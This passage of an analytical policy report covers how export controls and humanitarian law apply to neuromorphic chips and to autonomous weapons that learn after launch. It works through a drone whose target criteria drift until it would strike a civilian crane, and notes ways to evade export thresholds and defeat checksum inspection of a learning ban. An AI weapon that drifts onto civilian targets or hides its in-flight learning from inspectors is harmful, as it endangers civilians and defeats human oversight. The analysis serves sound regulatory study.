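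NorthPole is easy to measure this way because it does ordinary arithmetic. The 288-card system performs 60 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 208 trillion per card. If IBM counts multiplications and additions separately, as is usual, the score is $208\times8\approx1{,}670$. The chip's area is 795 square millimetres, so its density is 2.1, which keeps it outside both the strictest controls and the tier below them. If IBM counts each multiply-and-add as a single operation, the score and density both double and NorthPole falls into the lower tier.

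The U.S. export rule can cover spiking chips, since it names "neural processors" and "in-memory processors", but spiking chips score very low on its performance measure. Intel rates its Hala Point computer at up to 20 quadrillion operations per second, or about 17 trillion for each of its 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Multiplying that figure in trillions by 8 bits gives each chip a score of about 140. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* describes a much less restrictive category with a limit of 8 trillion operations per second, which each chip would still exceed.

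The measure fits spiking chips imperfectly because it uses the peak rate for calculations in which every input is active. If only 2% of a network's neurons fire at each step, a spiking chip can skip most of the calculations and run a much larger network than its score suggests. The measure is also hard to apply to analogue arrays, which add electrical currents that have no natural number of bits, so the maker would have to choose an equivalent bit count.

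The score also applies to each chip separately. Hala Point's chips together score about 160,000, as much as ten H100s, but no single chip comes near the limit. A buyer could also combine many small conventional processors that each fall below the limit, so this weakness is not specific to neuromorphic hardware. It matters less for neuromorphic computers for now, because nobody has used one to train a leading general-purpose model.

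### The "neural computers" entry

A much older export control explicitly covers brain-like hardware, under the term "neural computers". It is entry 4A004 on the list of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) agreed by the 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Each country applies the list through its own law. The entry also covers optical computers and systolic arrays, a type of parallel processor.

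The export control entry for neural computers defines them as devices designed or modified to mimic one or more neurons. They are distinguished by hardware that can change the weights and number of connections between their computing elements based on previous data. The definition sets no minimum speed, so a slow chip can qualify if it learns.

This definition comes close to the classification by architecture that Kashif and colleagues recommend. Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 probably qualify, even in a product with learning switched off, because the definition depends on what the hardware can do. NorthPole and TrueNorth probably do not, since neither can change its weights in response to data. A Jetson that learns through software would not qualify either, because its hardware has no special learning capability.

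The wording is less clear for simpler devices. Akida can adjust weights in its last layer, but a strict reading might also require the hardware to change the number of connections. A lawyer could also dispute whether a learning chip inside a toy is a "computer". The EU's control list (2025) exempts encryption products sold from stock in shops if buyers cannot easily change the encryption. The neural-computer entry has had no similar exemption, so a broad reading could require an export licence for a harmless toy that learns its owner's voice.

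The entry has survived many revisions and is probably still in force, but an exporter should check the current national text. Wassenaar published a revised list on December 5, 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), and the EU's latest update took effect on November 20, 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. Modernising the definition would be difficult because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Recent work has gone into other technologies. Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* highlights quantum computers, chip-making equipment and advanced computing chips among the changes in 2025.

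### Would energy per inference work better?

Publishing the energy each chip uses per answer, as Kashif and colleagues propose, would help buyers compare battery life. But it could not replace compute thresholds, because energy use is a very weak indicator of risk.

The Akida chip that Kaczmarek tested used about 45 microjoules to judge whether a simulated lunar rover was failing. An H100 serving 16 users needs about 63 joules, over a million times as much, to write a 300-token recipe with IBM's small language model. Yet a wrong answer from the Akida chip could lead the operator to lose a real rover, which is a more serious harm than a meal spoiled by a bad recipe.

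A legal limit based on energy would be hard to set, whether strict rules applied above it or below it. If a regulator applied them to language models that used more than 0.1 joules per token, they would cover IBM's model on the H100 (0.21 joules) but not on NorthPole (0.024 joules), although the model could give equally dangerous advice on both. If the rules applied below the limit instead, they would cover NorthPole along with many simple sensors.

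Energy use per token also depends on how the owner runs the chip. The H100 uses 1.7 joules per token when serving one user and 0.21 when serving 16, based on the same fixed power figure. A manufacturer could report the more favourable number unless the regulator specified the number of users, the required response time and whether to include the server.

Lower energy use can increase total harm by making each output cheaper. An H100 serving 16 users can produce about 4,800 tokens per second per kilowatt, while NorthPole cards can produce 42,000. A scammer could use the model to write about nine times as many messages on NorthPole with the same electricity.

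Energy records could still help check what developers report about training. If inspectors know how much electricity a data centre used and how much its chips need per operation, they can estimate the largest training run it could have completed. More efficient chips make a larger run possible with the same electricity, so inspectors would need to know which chips the data centre used.

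## What rules apply to a weapon that can learn in the field?

The main rules for weapons come from international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These duties apply whatever chip a weapon contains, but none of them deals specifically with a weapon that changes after launch. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, and export controls limit who can buy a chip but not what an army does with it.

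### What armed forces want from the hardware

A military drone often has to work without a radio link, because an enemy may jam the signal or use it to find the drone. It then has to process everything on board with a small battery, and neuromorphic hardware could help with this. Penn State's *$12M grant to build animal-inspired sensing for autonomous drones and robots* (2026) describes a US Army award for this purpose. The team plans a sensing node that processes signals in analogue form, because converting them to digital data uses much of the power in a drone's computer. Some of its circuits would respond only when two or more signals arrived almost together, which filters out irrelevant ones. The node would also disguise messages between drones as radio noise.

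The research covers sensing and communication, not choosing targets. The team plans yearly demonstrations, starting with a single prototype and building up to swarms.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones do not qualify, because a remote operator chooses their targets. The Penn State node could end up in an unarmed scout or an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, the chair of the international talks on these weapons explained that classification depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose.

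There seems to be no public record of a weapon in service that uses a neuromorphic chip to choose targets, or that learns after launch, but military secrecy makes this weak evidence that none exists. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official who denied that the department's AI selects or strikes targets on its own. But according to the revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

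### Why learning after launch is a separate problem

Many governments have lawyers review a new weapon before their forces use it, and Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires this of the protocol's parties. Engineers also test the weapon. A commander relies on the review and the tests when judging what an attack will probably do. If the weapon has learned since then, the commander is relying on findings about an earlier version.

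Suppose a drone hunts military radar trucks. It has stored a typical mast height of 8 metres, and it accepts a vehicle as a radar truck if the mast is within 3 metres of that. A civilian crane truck with a 4-metre mast is safe. Each time the drone identifies a radar truck, it moves the stored height 10% of the way towards the new example. On one patrol it sees only trucks with their masts lowered to 6 metres. After $n$ sightings, the stored height is

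$$h_n = 6 + 2\times 0.9^{\,n}.$$

After seven sightings this is 6.96 metres. The crane's mast now differs from it by only 2.96 metres, so the drone would attack the crane. Yet the drone identified all seven trucks correctly, and nobody tampered with it. A real network would combine many features, so an engineer could not spot the drift by reading one number.

The same thing would happen on an ordinary processor, but low-power hardware could make it harder to notice. A commander cannot check what a drone has learned while it keeps radio silence.

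In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript, Singapore's delegate argued that the legal standard concerns a weapon's expected effects. The law does not require perfect foresight, so a commander could meet the standard with a learning drone if engineers had limited the learning. For example, if they kept the stored height between 7.5 and 8.5 metres, the crane would always be at least 3.5 metres from the stored height.

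### The Red Cross's case for a ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for humanitarian law, bases its position on existing duties. Its delegate told the UN experts that people who use a weapon must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects. This does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but users cannot carry out the duty if the effects are unpredictable. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

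In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A radar truck is always military, whereas a house becomes a military objective only while soldiers use it, and a weapon might not detect that they have left. The limit would reduce mistakes but not eliminate them, since the drone in the example was already limited to radar trucks and still learned to include a crane.

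Deciding what counts as unpredictable is harder, since even a weapon with frozen weights sometimes misses. The ICRC's reasoning concerns a weapon's effects, so it would not justify a ban on every weapon whose weights change. For example, a missile that learned to correct for a damaged fin might land closer to where its commander expected.

### States that prefer existing law

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He argued that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep human control. Israel's delegate told the expert group that people can exercise judgement when they design a weapon, plan its mission and decide to activate it, without supervising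 it continuously. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene.

These states are right that a new ban would partly repeat existing law. A commander who launched the radar-hunting drone without being able to anticipate its effects would probably already be breaking that law. But each government now decides for itself, usually in private, whether a learning weapon is predictable enough. Austria's delegate warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. The air-defence example is an argument against requiring human approval of each shot. It doesn't justify learning during an attack, because an air-defence system can react just as quickly with frozen weights.

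### What the UN experts agreed

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems drafted elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would prohibit using such weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

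Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause names real-time machine learning as one way a system could modify them. The word "significantly" leaves each state to judge how much change is too much.

The term "mission parameters" may leave a larger gap. If the commander ordered the drone to attack radar trucks in one valley before 6 p.m., the drone left those orders unchanged and changed only what it classified as a radar truck. A government could argue that the drone had complied, although the result was the same as adding cranes to the target list. Another clause covers this case better because it asks states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, but lawyers cannot carry out that review during a patrol.

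The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Hours earlier, Türkiye's delegate had put on record an interpretation that the paragraph on mission parameters allows autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person authorised beforehand. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes, so the final wording on learning may be weaker than the December draft.

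The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and decisions require consensus. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts instead have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

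### Does the American directive cover learning?

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces use it. Some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend bases against incoming missiles, are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying that no weapon had needed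 the senior review up to March 2019.

The directive is stricter about testing after changes. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, engineers must test any further change to check that critical safety features still work. They must also look for new "operating states", which may need extra tests. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms or intended targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

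These rules do not clearly cover a weapon that changes itself. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a network's weights form a vector. Under a literal reading, every weight update would create a new operating state. A chip that learned as fast as the Loihi 2 object learner would create about 3,000 a second, too many to test. The Pentagon more likely had in mind modes such as searching, tracking and attacking. Under that reading, the radar-hunting drone would never enter a new state. Officials could also decide that its algorithm had not changed, because it still used the same learning rule.

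In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would put the review process into law and require records of the data and logic behind target selection. For a learning weapon, a useful record would have to include the weights at the time of each attack. The bill's prospects were uncertain in the summer, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

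The Pentagon wants faster approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that sets a 10-day target for their legal reviews. The order also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon would have to decide whether learning can count as such a change, and someone would have to notice that the weapon had changed.

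### Would a ban on learning in flight work?

The simplest proposal is to ban learning between a weapon's activation and its recovery. This would have prevented the mistake with the crane. It would also stop an enemy from retraining the drone, for example by gradually lowering the masts on decoys until the drone ignored real trucks with raised masts.

| What the weapon learns in flight | What a ban would prevent | What the armed forces would lose |
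|---|---|---|
| To recognise targets | Drift towards civilian objects, and training by enemy decoys | Quick adaptation to new camouflage |
| To filter radio signals | Learning to ignore an important signal | Adaptation to new jamming |
| To navigate | Learned errors that lead it outside its permitted area | Better navigation when satellite signals fail |
| To control its motors | Corrections that make it unstable | Compensation for damage |

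The military often loses little if a weapon's target recognition can't learn in the field. If a drone flies for 40 minutes, engineers can retrain and test its network after it lands. A single-use weapon has little time to learn, and its own copy of what it learned is destroyed with it. The loss would be greater for an underwater vehicle that spent months out of contact.

Banning motor learning could make a weapon more dangerous. The damaged inspection drone described earlier would have kept a tilt of 10 degrees if its learning had stopped halfway, and an armed drone in that condition might crash into a house. A better rule would ban only learning that can affect which targets the weapon identifies or attacks. Engineers would have to keep the targeting networks separate from the networks that continue to learn. If the target recogniser shared a sensing layer with the navigation system, learning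 in that layer could also affect targeting.

A ban that covered only changes to weights would also leave a loophole. In the example, the drone replaces its stored height $h$ with $0.9h + 0.1x$, where $x$ is the mast height it has just measured. A leaky neuron with $\lambda = 0.9$ can do the same calculation in its membrane potential, provided the potential updates only when the drone sees a truck. The stored height could therefore drift in the same way with every weight locked. The ban would have to cover any memory that changes what the weapon accepts as a target, while still allowing the weapon to remember where a target was a second ago.

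### Could an inspector check it?

On a digital chip such as Loihi 2, an inspector could compare checksums of the weights from before launch and after landing to see whether the weights had changed. The army would not have to reveal the weights themselves. States guard such information closely, and Türkiye insisted that the UN text must not require them to share source code or training data.

Matching checksums would not prove that the army had obeyed the ban. The chip could learn during the flight and reload its old weights before landing, or store what it learned in its membrane potentials instead of its weights. A weapon that explodes leaves nothing to compare. In memristor arrays, the weights drift even without learning, so an army that had obeyed the ban could fail an exact comparison. An inspector who allowed for drift, however, might miss a small deliberate change.

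It would be easier to inspect a chip that cannot learn, such as NorthPole, or one whose learning circuits the manufacturer had permanently disabled. The inspector would still have to check that no other processor on board could rewrite the weights. A lock on learning that the army can open would give a rival much less assurance.

The convention has no inspectors, and armies are unlikely to let rivals examine their weapons this closely. A military's own testers already have the necessary access, so a ban would be more practical as a national rule. The Pentagon could add such a rule to its overdue directive without waiting for the UN talks, and its testers could refuse to approve any weapon whose target criteria can change in flight.
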